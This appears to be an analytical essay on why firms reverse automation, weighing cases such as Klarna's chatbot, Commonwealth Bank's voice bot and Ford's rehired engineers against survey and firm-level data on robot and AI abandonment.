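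Watching the machine closely doesn't solve the problem, because research cited by Bainbridge found that even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Automatic alarms can monitor the machine, but somebody then has to notice when an alarm fails. A manager might require operators to write down readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. The machine can also compensate for a developing fault, so that operators don't notice it until it is too large to control. Bainbridge therefore argues that when automatic systems fail, the failure should be obvious.

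More reliable automation gives operators less practice at manual control. Suppose five crews take turns running a plant, and a fault requires manual control once a month. Each crew takes over about 2.4 times a year. If engineers reduce the faults to one a year, each crew takes over about once every five years. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. Firms can easily leave out that cost when they estimate how much labour automation will save.

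Automation can make the plant safer even if crews get worse at taking over. If faults that need a takeover fall from 12 a year to one, and the share crews mishandle rises from 5% to 30%, mishandled faults fall from 0.6 a year to 0.3. In this example, the plant becomes more dangerous only if crews mishandle more than 60% of takeovers. The net effect depends on how much skill the crews lose and how much rarer the faults become.

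An employee who receives a cold transfer from a chatbot is in a milder version of the operator's position, because they have seen none of the conversation that went wrong. An accurate summary would help, as would regular work on ordinary cases. But the firm bought the chatbot to handle those cases, and Bainbridge warns that automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder.

### "Re-manualization"

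Firms also return office work to people without much publicity. Artur Modliński of the University of Lodz and colleagues in Finland and Spain interviewed managers who used robotic process automation, software that repeats clerical steps such as copying figures from one program into another. They coined the word "re-manualization" for giving such tasks back to people.

All the managers considered the software efficient, according to Science in Poland's *Scientists investigate trend of people taking over jobs of robots*. Some blamed the reversals on managers who had been too enthusiastic and had not understood what the software could do, or who had introduced it without preparing their staff. Others mentioned errors in the code, new laws, changes to the firm's own procedures, and a lack of experts or money to update the software.

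New laws and procedures can undo an automation that worked well at first, because they turn every case into an exception at once. Suppose the software saves $20,000 a year and each change to it costs $15,000. The firm gains $5,000 in a year with one change but loses $10,000 in a year with two. A three-month pilot may not include any changes.

Managers also described employees who "stole" tasks from robots that were doing them correctly. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators similarly switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. In both cases, workers took tasks back before anyone in charge decided that they should. They may have been protecting their jobs, or they may have known about exceptions that their managers didn't.

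The interviews show that reversals can have many causes besides poor software, but not how common each cause is. Managers who like a system may also find it easier to blame the staff than the software. The researchers considered re-manualization rare. The managers were talking about software that follows fixed rules, which a small change in a form can break. Generative AI may cope better with such changes.

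### Which failures lead to a reversal?

Most of the failures that made firms go back were frequent, easy to see, and harmful to the firm itself. The table sorts some of the cases by their main failure, though several had more than one.

| Case | Main failure | What the deployer could see | Who paid | What the deployer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM's Hamtramck plant | Linked steps | Output at half of capacity | GM | Kept spending on automation |
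| Tesla's Model 3 line | Linked steps | Weekly output below target | Tesla | Gave some work back to people |
| Boeing's 777 robots | Linked steps | Bad rivets and unfinished jobs | Boeing | Used a simpler drill and more manual fastening |
| McDonald's voice ordering | Exceptions | Staff stepping in on about a fifth of orders | McDonald's and its customers | Ended the trial |
| Starbucks' counting app | Moved work | Complaints about miscounts | Starbucks | Withdrew the app |
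| Dollar General's self-checkout | Moved work | Missing stock | Dollar General | Removed it from most stores |
| Kroger's closed warehouses | Under-used capacity | Too few orders | Kroger | Closed three sites |
| HMRC's move online | Exceptions and moved work | Long queues and complaints | Mostly callers | Dropped a plan to close a helpline |
| Metrorail's ban on manual driving | Exceptions and takeover | Trains overrunning platforms | Passengers and an operator | Restricted automatic running after a death |

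GM shows that these conditions aren't enough, because it was rich enough to put up with constant, obvious and expensive trouble at Hamtramck.

HMRC's case shows that a deployer may go back even when the failure mostly hurts other people, if those people can put enough pressure on it. In March 2024, after a public outcry, HMRC dropped its plan to close a helpline, according to the BBC's *People face 23-minute wait for HMRC helplines*. That May, the Treasury announced another £51 million for HMRC's telephone service, Fortune (2024) reported. By then callers were waiting almost 23 minutes on average, compared with five minutes in 2018–19.

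Famous cases also make the pattern look stronger than it is, because reporters and researchers rarely hear about failures the deployer hasn't noticed. Even a failure the deployer notices can hide a worse one, as the overruns at Metrorail did.

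## Which recent AI deployments were reversed, and was AI the reason?

When the press says a company has reversed an AI deployment, it usually means the company has started hiring. *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) named Klarna and Ford as companies that were rehiring because AI had not worked as well as expected. But a company can hire people without taking work away from AI, and it can cancel layoffs while keeping the software that was supposed to justify them. Klarna, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Ford and IBM are four of the best-known cases, and none has announced that it switched its AI off.

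### Klarna

In early 2024, Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, launched a customer service chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *Klarna*, a promotional page, the chatbot handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers were as satisfied with it as with people, resolved their issues in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and made 25% fewer repeat inquiries. The chatbot was expected to add $40 million to Klarna's profit in 2024.

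Klarna stopped hiring anyone but engineers, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said AI could already do every job that people do. In May 2025 he seemed to change his mind. He told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and had ended up with "lower quality", and that customers must always be able to reach a person (Ivanova, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, 2025).

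The hiring behind those headlines amounted to two freelance agents in a pilot. Klarna planned to let such agents choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. A spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna was otherwise still not replacing employees who left and was "very much still AI-first".

A week later, Siemiatkowski said the headlines were wrong. He told Kantrowitz in *Klarna CEO* (2025) that the chatbot was handling about 1.3 million requests a month, the work of some 800 people, and could now answer harder questions than at first, such as why Klarna had refused someone a service. He said the new human agents would handle complicated conversations that Klarna had been sending to outside contractors.

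If the new agents took over work from contractors, no work went from the chatbot back to people. Siemiatkowski's remark about quality may also have been partly about those contractors, because he went on to say that Klarna would invest in "the quality of the human support". But he had a reason to play down any problem with the chatbot, since Klarna was about to go public, which it did that September.

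Outsiders have published little evidence about the quality of Klarna's chatbot. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tried it in 2024, found that it recited the company's documentation and quickly passed him to a person, though it didn't make things up. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive (2025) that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna "overpivoted" to cutting costs. Klarna maintains that satisfaction never dropped.

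Leggett and Klarna could both be right, because an average can hide a small group of unhappy customers. Suppose customers rate human agents 4.3 out of 5 on average, whatever their question. If the nine in ten customers with simple questions give the chatbot an average of 4.45, and the rest give it an average of 3, its overall average is also 4.3.

Klarna's "700 agents" are an estimate of labour it didn't need, not a count of people it dismissed. Siemiatkowski said in August 2024 that Klarna had gone from about 5,000 positions to 3,800 in a year almost entirely by not replacing people who left, according to The Star's *Sweden's Klarna says AI chatbots help shrink headcount* (2024). Klarna had 5,527 employees in December 2022, about 4,200 when it announced the chatbot's first results, and 3,422 in December 2024, as Hogg reported in *Klarna froze hiring because of AI* (2024). More than 60% of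 the decline therefore came before that announcement. A spokesperson told Hogg that AI did not directly explain the decline in 2023.

The estimate is hard to interpret. In the chatbot's first month, 2.3 million conversations were counted as the work of 700 agents, or about 3,300 conversations each. By May 2025, 1.3 million errands were counted as the work of 800 agents, or about 1,600 errands each. Perhaps one errand takes several conversations, or the chatbot was handling longer tasks by then.

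In November 2025, Siemiatkowski told investors that the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Klarna's spending on customer service and operations had risen to $50 million a quarter, from $42 million a year earlier. That increase is compatible with a saving, because the chatbot was already running in the earlier quarter and Klarna had grown since. If the spending had risen as fast as revenue, it would have reached about $53 million. But the $60 million is the difference between what Klarna spent and what it estimates it would have spent without the chatbot, and outsiders can't check that estimate.

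Klarna's more recent accounts are just as mixed. Its *Q2 2026 Earnings Release* (2026) reports that customer service and operations cost $57 million, up 18% from a year earlier. Revenue rose by 27% and active customers by only 8%, so the cost fell from 5.8% to 5.5% of revenue but rose from 43 to 48 cents per customer. Klarna may be paying for better human agents, or customers may need more help because they use more of its products. Its payment card, for instance, had 6.5 million active users, up from 1.3 million. The category also includes operations unrelated to the chatbot.

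Klarna has since expanded its use of AI. Siemiatkowski expects the workforce to shrink from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030, again without layoffs (Munis, *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*, 2026). On November 17, Klarna announced an AI assistant that can choose a product and buy it for the customer (Klarna, *From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). Klarna first offered it to a small group of early users (EconoTimes, *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*, 2026).

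Klarna adjusted its use of AI in 2025 rather than reversing it. The company gave up the idea that some customers could do without a person, but it kept the chatbot and gave it more work.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" to deal with callers. It cancelled the cuts the next month.

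The bank had said the bot was reducing the number of calls. According to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, staff said calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phone. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

CBA then told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologised to the 45 employees and let them keep their jobs, move to another job at the bank, or leave with a payment. It also told a trade publication that it was reviewing its internal processes, according to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*.

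The union says managers admitted they had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for months. If so, they misjudged demand, which is a different mistake from misjudging the bot. According to press reports, the bank claimed the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week. Suppose staff had been taking 50,000 calls a week. If customers began making 10% more calls and the bot removed 2,000, staff would have to take 53,000. The bank would then need more people than before, even though the bot had cut calls by as much as the bank claimed.

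Quartz gives a harsher account, in which the bot "buckled under the workload" and generated the extra calls. That could happen if the bot didn't help callers and they rang again, much as an American health insurer's customers called more often after it put their claims online. But neither the bank nor the union has publicly said that the bot caused extra calls, and the union would have had good reason to. Nobody has published how often the bot failed, so the case is poor evidence about the technology.

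The planned cut looks too large even if calls had fallen as claimed. At ten minutes each, 2,000 calls take 333 hours, which is about nine full-time jobs, or about 15 if staff spend only 60% of their paid time on calls. Perhaps CBA expected the bot to improve, or wanted to cut the jobs anyway. The union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, accused it of trying to "dress up job cuts as innovation". She was campaigning against the bank at the time, but these figures partly support her accusation.

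CBA reversed a staffing decision but, as far as its statements show, kept the bot. The decision affected fewer than 2% of its roughly 2,400 contact centre workers. CBA reversed the decision within weeks, probably because the people answering the phones could see that the bank's claim was wrong and had a union that could take the matter to a tribunal.

### Ford

In June 2026, Ford executives told reporters that the company had brought in 350 veteran engineers over three years, partly because its automated quality systems had not worked as well as it hoped. Charles Poon, the vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had "mistakenly" thought it could feed its design requirements to AI and get a high-quality product, Motor1 reported. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said Ford had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results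 it wanted, according to Solis.

Ford admitted its misjudgement more plainly than most companies do. Poon said that AI is only as good as the information used to train it, and that Ford had paid too little attention to what its most experienced engineers knew. Some of those engineers left before Ford could put their knowledge into its automated systems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*. Boeing had a similar problem with its 777 robots because it had never measured how much its mechanics adjusted as they worked.

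But only some of the 350 engineers were rehired. The headline of The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers after its AI got vehicle quality* (2026) suggests that Ford replaced them all with AI and then took them back, but the article says that Ford "rehired, newly hired, or promoted" them. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*, reports that some came from Ford's suppliers. It is also unclear whether AI pushed out the veterans who had left, and Poon was vague about why they did. Ford has cut some 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020, but Detroit's carmakers have together cut more than 20,000, so Ford may have had reasons other than AI to shrink.

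The exaggerated version has entered at least one public database. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about harm from AI. According to the AI-generated summary in its entry *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures* (2026), Ford replaced experienced engineers with AI, and 94 recalls and safety incidents resulted. The entry lists 11 articles about the same announcement. The monitor's software classified seven as reports of an AI incident and four as background, and put two Bloomberg articles in different categories. A count of AI failures based on these classifications would depend partly on how journalists worded their headlines.

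Most of the technology was probably not generative AI either. Ford began recruiting the veterans around mid-2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, so the systems that had disappointed the company must have been mostly older. The best-described system today uses smartphone cameras to check hoses and electrical connections on the assembly line. Ford's experience is therefore closer to Boeing's than to Klarna's.

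Ford kept that camera system and now uses it in 33 plants. When the system finds a fault, it alerts a worker, who corrects it. Ford also added more than 100,000 automated software tests and a team of 40 to check software quality. The veterans review designs every week, train younger engineers and reprogram the AI tools. Ford now relies on experienced people to find weaknesses that it had once hoped the software would catch.

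Ford's quality ranking improved, but that doesn't prove the veterans were the cause. In June 2026 Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in a survey by the research firm JD Power, up from tenth a year earlier. It had already been recruiting veterans for about two years when it ranked tenth, and it was making several other changes at the same time. The survey also covers only the first 90 days of ownership, during which Ford owners reported 152 problems per 100 vehicles.

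Ford had already issued 51 recalls in 2026, covering more than 11 million vehicles. Galhotra argues that recall costs lag behind improvements in quality, which is reasonable, since many recalls involve older cars. That lag also means it will take years to find out whether the new cars last.

### IBM

IBM is an even weaker example of a reversal. Quartz reports that an AI system handled about 94% of requests to IBM's human resources department but could not resolve the other 6%, some of which required ethical judgment. IBM later announced that it would triple its U.S. entry-level hiring in 2026. Information Age had already listed IBM among companies that rehired staff after replacing them with AI.

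The hiring plan covers every part of IBM, so its purpose is not to return the 94% of requests that the AI handles to people. Nickle LaMoreaux, the chief human resources officer, said IBM needed entry-level employees now to have experienced ones in three to five years. That is a sensible reason to hire even if the AI does its job perfectly. The remaining 6% of requests could take up much more than 6% of the work, since hard cases take longer, but IBM could handle them without tripling its entry-level hiring.

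### What the surveys measured

Several companies have surveyed managers about layoffs and AI, and news reports often quote the results as if they measured AI's failure rate. Most of these companies sell something that an employer that regrets layoffs might buy. Orgvue sells workforce-planning software, and Robert Half is a staffing firm. Careerminds promotes a skills-mapping product, including in its published survey, according to Innovative Human Capital.

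Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025) reports the results of the company's first survey, and TechIntelPro's *Orgvue Research* (2026) reports those of the second. HRD's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* reports the Careerminds results, and Quartz reported Robert Half's results.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
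|---|---|---|
| Orgvue, February–March 2025 | 1,163 senior leaders in eight countries and territories | 39% made people redundant because of AI, and 55% of those admitted wrong decisions about it |
| Orgvue, September 2025 | 300 human resources managers in the US | 32% of organisations that cut jobs to get savings from AI had rehired |
| Careerminds, February 2026 | 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the past year | After layoffs because of AI, 33% had refilled a quarter to half of the jobs, and 36% more than half |
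| Robert Half | Hiring managers in the US | Nearly one in three had cut a job, citing AI, and then filled it or a similar one |

In Orgvue's survey, 39% of leaders had made people redundant, and 55% of those admitted to "wrong decisions" about the redundancies. That is 21% of all the leaders surveyed, although Orgvue's title gives the impression that most businesses regret replacing people with AI. "Wrong decisions" is also vague, because a leader might have cut too many people, or the wrong people, without thinking that AI was unable to do the work. Quartz, citing CNBC, made the stronger claim that these leaders had called the cuts themselves a mistake.

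Careerminds found that about 68% of organisations had refilled at least a quarter of the jobs, more than twice the share that had rehired in Orgvue's second survey. The surveys differed in their respondents and questions, but the gap is large for surveys carried out five months apart. Orgvue's 32% may also be based on few answers. If a third of its 300 respondents came from organisations that had cut jobs for this reason, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way.

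Reports of the Careerminds survey also differ on what employers did. HRD describes employers refilling jobs, while PropertyCasualty360's *AI layoff regret is surging but will employees return* (2026) describes them rehiring the people they had laid off. These are different claims, because a company can refill a job by hiring someone new.

Visier, a company that analyses staff records, looked at 142 companies with 2.4 million employees in 2025 and found that about 5% of laid-off workers had returned to their old employer. The Careerminds figures imply that the average employer refilled at least 26% of the jobs. Visier's records don't depend on anyone's memory, but both figures could be accurate, because Visier's covers layoffs for every reason and leaves out new people hired into the same jobs.

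Careerminds's account of Klarna also gives readers reason to be cautious. It says customer satisfaction "fell sharply" and Siemiatkowski started rehiring for the roles Klarna had cut. Klarna reported no such fall, and it had hired two freelancers.

Some widely quoted numbers are predictions, not measurements. Forrester predicted that employers would quietly reverse half of the layoffs they attributed to AI, often by hiring abroad or at lower pay. Gartner predicted in 2025 that by 2027 half of the organisations expecting AI to significantly shrink their customer service workforce would abandon those plans. Even if Gartner is right, that won't tell us how many deployments were reversed, because an organisation that abandons a plan may never have automated anything. Gartner's finding that only about a fifth of customer service leaders had reduced staff because of AI is better evidence, because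 it concerns what they had already done.

The surveys also lack a comparison with ordinary layoffs. Companies often cut jobs in a bad year and hire again when business improves. If they refill a third of the jobs they cut for other reasons, then refilling a third of the jobs they cut because of AI isn't evidence of a problem specific to AI.

### Layoffs wrongly attributed to AI

Such a comparison would still mislead if employers gave false reasons for their layoffs. Critics call it "AI-washing" when a company blames AI for cuts made for other reasons. It sounds better to investors to say that AI has made workers unnecessary than to admit that sales are poor or that the company overhired. Rehiring after such layoffs is only weak evidence about AI.

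The best evidence that this is common comes from companies' regulatory filings. Orgvue's *Fortune 500 companies struggling to deliver tangible benefits from AI* (2026) analysed the annual reports of 475 of the largest American companies. About half, or some 247, reported a restructuring, and fewer than 10% of those (at most about 24 companies) mentioned AI or automation in connection with it. Orgvue linked 73% of the restructurings to traditional aims, such as cutting costs or simplifying the organisation.

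Companies have to be more careful in these reports than in interviews because investors can sue them over false statements. But a company that uses AI to cut costs can truthfully report the result as cost reduction without mentioning AI. Orgvue would also like employers to believe that they need better planning more than they need fewer people.

Human resources managers gave similar answers in Orgvue's September 2025 survey. They attributed 43% of workforce reductions to economic conditions and 31% to restructuring, and 69% of the managers said organisations used AI to justify wider changes. These are the opinions of people who often carry out layoffs but may not know why the chief executive ordered them.

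American employers, however, have begun to blame AI for layoffs much more often. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced layoffs, found that employers attributed 38,579 job cuts to AI in May 2026. That was about 40% of all cuts announced that month, and AI was the reason employers gave most often for the third month in a row. Block, a payments company, openly linked AI to its decision to lay off about 4,000 people, nearly half its staff, according to PropertyCasualty360. The same article says that many other organisations have been reluctant to admit how much AI contributed to their layoffs. If so, the totals leave out some layoffs to which AI contributed.

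Challenger's count can't settle the dispute, because it records the reasons employers give, and the dispute is over whether those reasons are true. But the filings may already be out of date, because most describe 2025, before AI became the leading stated reason in Challenger's count. The objection is therefore strong for layoffs through 2025, including most of those in the rehiring surveys. It is weaker for 2026, when AI could do much more and employers were more willing to say they had relied on it.

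Companies that use AI as a pretext for layoffs can make AI failures look more common than they are. In a hypothetical example, 100 companies blame AI for layoffs, but 60 of them cut jobs because business was bad. Of those 60, 24 rehire when business improves. Of the 40 that did rely on AI, eight rehire because it can't do the work. A survey would show that 32% of the companies had rehired after AI layoffs, the same share that Orgvue found, but only eight of the 100 would have rehired because AI fell short.

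Surveys of rehiring can also make AI look better than it is, because a company whose AI falls short may instead leave the remaining staff to cope, send the work to contractors abroad, or let customers wait. Records of the work itself would be better evidence, such as how many calls a bot resolved, how many of those callers rang again, and how many calls staff took before and after the bot was introduced. CBA must have had some of those numbers when it decided to cut 45 jobs, but the union says the bank refused to be open about call volumes.

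## How common are reversals, and do firms also expect too little?

Cases like Boeing's and Klarna's can't show how often automation fails, because reporters covered them only when something seemed to have gone wrong. Suppose 1,000 firms automate a task, and 900 succeed, 60 give the work back to people, and 40 keep a system that loses money. If reporters cover half of the reversals, one in 100 of the successes and none of the other failures, they will write about 30 reversals and nine successes. Their readers might conclude that firms reverse three-quarters of automations, when the true share is 6%. They also wouldn't learn about the 40 firms that should have reversed but kept their systems.

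To measure the reversal rate, researchers have to choose a group of firms before the outcome of their automation is known, then follow them. The best industrial data of this kind come from the Encuesta sobre Estrategias Empresariales (ESEE), an annual survey of around 1,900 Spanish manufacturers that has included a question about robots since 1990.

### Robots in Spanish factories

*Industrial Robots and Where to Find Them*, a master's project by Camilo, Gökalp and colleagues at the Barcelona School of Economics, used the ESEE to study firms that gave up their robots and found that a substantial number of manufacturers had done so.

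*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020; later published in the *Economic Journal*) uses the same survey to follow 4,446 firms that had no robots when they joined it. Of these, 644 later adopted robots. By the end of the data, 397 of the adopters (62%) had kept their robots throughout, 177 (27%) had stopped using them, and 70 (11%) had switched back and forth. All 70 must have stopped at least once, so 247 adopters (38%) gave up robots at some point. That figure depends on firms having answered the questionnaires accurately.

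Those answers are crude. Firms ticked yes or no for "robotics" in a list of production systems, so two employees filling in the form in different years might answer differently about the same machine. Even rare errors would create many false reversals, because most firms never had robots. Suppose 4,000 firms never use robots, each answers the question three times, and 1% of answers are wrong. About 39 firms will answer no, yes, no, and seem to have adopted robots and then dropped them. If 3% are wrong, about 113 will, nearly half as many as the 247 that Koch and colleagues found.

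The answers are still informative, though. Koch and colleagues found that firms invested more in machinery shortly before they reported their first robots. Similar firms that never reported robots had no such increase around the year they seemed most likely to adopt them. But this check covers firms that started using robots, and it may not work for firms that stopped, since stopping doesn't require buying anything.

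Other features of the survey made it miss some reversals. It generally included questions about robots only every four years, so a firm that bought a robot in 1999 and scrapped it in 2001 could answer no in both 1998 and 2002. Firms that adopted robots just before the last round, in 2014, could not later report giving them up. The true rate could therefore be well above or below 38%.

Camilo and colleagues also report that over half of the firms that dropped their robots did so within four years. If 38% of adopters stopped and about half of those did so within four years, roughly a fifth of all adopters stopped that soon. Even this estimate is imprecise because of the four-year gap between reports of robot use. A firm that reported robots only in 2002 might have used them for a few months or for almost eight years.

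Abandonment was common, but robots still spread. About 6% of the surveyed firms used them in 1990 and more than 20% in 2014. Koch and colleagues estimate that adopting robots raised a firm's output by 20–25% within four years and its employment by about 10%. Camilo and colleagues warn, based on simulations, that ignoring abandonment can lead researchers to overestimate the benefits of automation. That is a reasonable worry, but Koch and colleagues got similar results whether they included all 644 adopters or only the 397 that kept their robots.

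### Why firms gave up their robots

Most of these firms probably did not hand the work back to people. Camilo and colleagues found that firms that abandoned robots used less labour and had more capital per worker. A firm that replaced robots with workers would normally show the opposite. Some may have shrunk, stopped making the product that needed the robots, or bought other machines. Buying other machines could count as a reversal if they were simpler, but dropping a product would not. So the 38% figure is better evidence of how often firms stopped using robots than of how often people got their old work back.

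To explain the pattern, Camilo and colleagues built a model in which a firm repeatedly decides whether to adopt robots, drop them or bring them back, and identified two effects. In the "revelation effect", a firm learns the full cost of maintaining robots only by using them, and drops them if the cost is too high. In the "productivity effect", bigger and more productive firms are more likely to adopt robots, while the firms that drop them tend to be less productive.

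A firm can make a sensible decision to buy robots and still drop them later because of the revelation effect. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 to install and saves $100,000 a year before upkeep. Upkeep will cost either $60,000 or $130,000 a year, with equal probability, and the firm can only find out which by running the robot for a year. If it had to keep the robot for five years, it would lose $25,000 on average. If it can stop after one year, it gains $35,000 on average, because before installation costs it makes $200,000 over five years in the good case and loses only $30,000 in the bad one. Buying the robot is therefore the right decision, even though half of the firms that buy one will abandon it after a year.

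Because of the productivity effect, a firm can give up robots even if it has learned nothing new about them. Suppose robots cost $200,000 a year to run and save $2 on each product. A firm that makes 150,000 products a year gains $100,000, and one that makes 105,000 gains $10,000. If sales at both fall by 10%, the larger firm still gains $70,000, but the smaller one loses $11,000 by keeping its robots.

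Firm size fits this explanation. Going by the averages that Koch and colleagues report, a typical firm that kept its robots had about 130 employees, compared with about 86 for one that stopped. Of the characteristics they tested, only output helped predict whether a firm would stop, and doubling it lowered the chance by only about two percentage points. Surprises about cost, bad luck and wrong answers could therefore still explain much of why firms stopped. The students' simulations reproduce the pattern of adoption and abandonment in the data, so the two effects could explain it, but the simulations don't show how many firms each effect accounts for, or that the firms had expected too much.

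### How many American firms use AI, and how many stop?

There is much less data on AI. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks and whether they expect to in the next six months. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms were using AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The figure was higher when weighted by employment, at 32%, because large firms are more likely to use AI.

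The firms expected that 22% would be using AI within six months. By May 3, 2026, near the end of that period, 19.8% were using it, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Use had grown by less than half as much as firms predicted. The rate of use was about 40% in the information sector, 34% in finance and insurance, and 14% in retail.

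Most of these firms have delegated too little work to AI for a reversal to affect many jobs. In the working paper, 57% of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to help people with tasks. AI had led to job cuts at 2% of firms.

The wording of a survey can change these rates more than a year of real growth does. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, reports that use by that measure rose from 4.6% of firms at the start of 2024 to 10%. The bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, and reported use almost doubled, according to TechInformed. Estimates vary even more across surveys. The Federal Reserve (2026) cites a review of 16 surveys in which estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about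 5% to 40%.

None of these rates measures how many firms gave AI up. A rise in use from 18% to 19.8% could mean that 1.8% of firms started and none stopped, or that 5.8% started and 4% stopped, in which case more than a fifth of the original users gave up. A firm that uses AI only for its quarterly accounts would also seem to stop and start, because the question covers just two weeks.

The nearest thing to evidence of a retreat is a fall in AI use among large firms in the summer of 2025. Notebookcheck's *AI adoption dips for first time as tech stocks keep climbing* reports that the share of firms with more than 250 employees that used AI fell from 13.5% to 12% between June and August. Unless the fall was a sampling error, more of these firms stopped using AI than started. By the first months of 2026, the rate for firms of about this size had risen to 37%. The new wording explains much of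 that increase, but if it doubled the rate for large firms, as it roughly did for firms in general, it would have raised the rate only from 12% to 24%.

Researchers would need to survey the same firms repeatedly to find an abandonment rate for AI like the Spanish one for robots. Firms might abandon AI more often than Spanish factories abandoned robots, since cancelling a chatbot subscription costs far less than scrapping a robot.

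### Tax advisers who expected too little

Firms that underestimate automation get even less attention than firms whose automation fails without publicity, because a firm that never tries a system has nothing to reverse. To learn about firms that never tried one, researchers have to ask them directly.

For *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) invited every licensed tax adviser in Germany to take a survey and analyzed answers from 1,736 of them. The respondents, mostly self-employed people running small firms, estimated what share of the core tasks in four occupations could already be automated. The researchers compared these estimates with ratings from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, whose experts judge whether a computer could do each task without human help.

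| Occupation | Experts' rating | Respondents who guessed lower |
|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% |

The result for tax clerks means little, because nobody can guess higher than 100%. The result for auditors is more convincing, because respondents had plenty of room to guess too high, yet only about one in nine guessed at or above the experts' rating.

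The experts' ratings may still be a poor standard. They give every core task in an occupation equal weight and measure whether a machine could do it, not whether it would do it reliably at an acceptable cost. A tax adviser who thinks software could fill in a client's return but would make too many expensive mistakes might give a low number and be right not to delegate the task. So the survey is good evidence that respondents underestimated AI's capability, at least as the experts judged it, but weaker evidence that they automated too little.

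The researchers then randomly divided the respondents into four equal groups. Respondents in one group saw only their own estimates. The other three groups also saw the experts' ratings: one for the two lower-skilled occupations, one for the two higher-skilled ones, and one for all four. People who saw all four ratings raised their own estimates by an average of 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the occupation. Those who saw ratings for only two occupations also raised their estimates for the other two.

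The correction did not detectably change how many people firms planned to hire or dismiss over the next three years, and Brüll and colleagues found no effect on job advertisements either. It raised respondents' expected revenue growth by 1.6 percentage points and expected profit growth by 2.6, but expected wage growth by only 0.3. It also made respondents about 5 percentage points more likely to plan training for their staff.

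Firms have good reasons to keep their clerks even if software could do all their tasks. Germany had more than 3.5 vacancies for each unemployed clerk in 2023, so a firm that automated some of its clerks' work could use them to serve more clients. Respondents also said clients want personal explanations and confidentiality. Some clients still deliver a year's receipts in a box. German law requires a licensed adviser for certain filings, and a government fee schedule largely fixes prices, which lets firms keep much of what they save.

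In mid-2026, managers in other German industries did expect AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially of entry-level employees. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 manufacturing and information-economy firms, and two-thirds of the managers used AI at least several times a week. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would hire more experienced people to check AI's work, but the managers expected to hire fewer of them too.

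Rost and Stephany asked half of the managers to imagine needing more capacity for standardised tasks, and the other half for tasks that require judgment and knowledge of the context. The second group was less willing to use AI instead of hiring someone, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale, and thought human oversight slightly more important. This caution is sensible, though what people find complex is an imperfect guide to what AI does badly. Nobody will know until 2028 whether the managers' hiring forecasts were too high or too low.

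### Forecasts of AI progress

People who forecast AI progress have also sometimes underestimated it. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, close to the result of 40.7%. But the median was 60% for a test of simple computer tasks, on which AI scored 72.6%, and 62% for a cybersecurity test, on which it scored 82%. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, likewise found in an older analysis that users of the forecasting site Metaculus had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

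### How a firm can expect too much and too little

Some firms give AI work it can't do even as forecasters underestimate its progress, partly because the two groups are predicting different things. Forecasters predict how well the best models will score on a public test, which measures capability. A firm that automates its customer service has to predict how reliably one particular system will answer its own customers, and at what cost. Rapid progress on a test like FrontierMath doesn't guarantee that AI will handle refunds correctly.

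A single firm can both overestimate current AI and underestimate how quickly it will improve. Suppose a firm needs a system that gets 95% of cases right. The system now on sale gets 88% right, and its successor in two years will get 99% right. The firm believes the current figure is 96% and expects it to rise by only one percentage point in those two years. It deploys the system, sees far too many errors and withdraws it. It now knows the true figure is 88%, but if it still expects a one-point improvement, it will predict that the successor will get only 89% right and won't test it. Its forecast for the successor was two points too low before the failure, and correcting its estimate of the current system has made the forecast ten points too low.

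This makes it risky to draw a general lesson from a reversal. A firm may be right that the system it bought in 2024 could not do a job, but the claim that AI can't do that job is a forecast, which a better system may soon prove wrong.

### The hot stove effect

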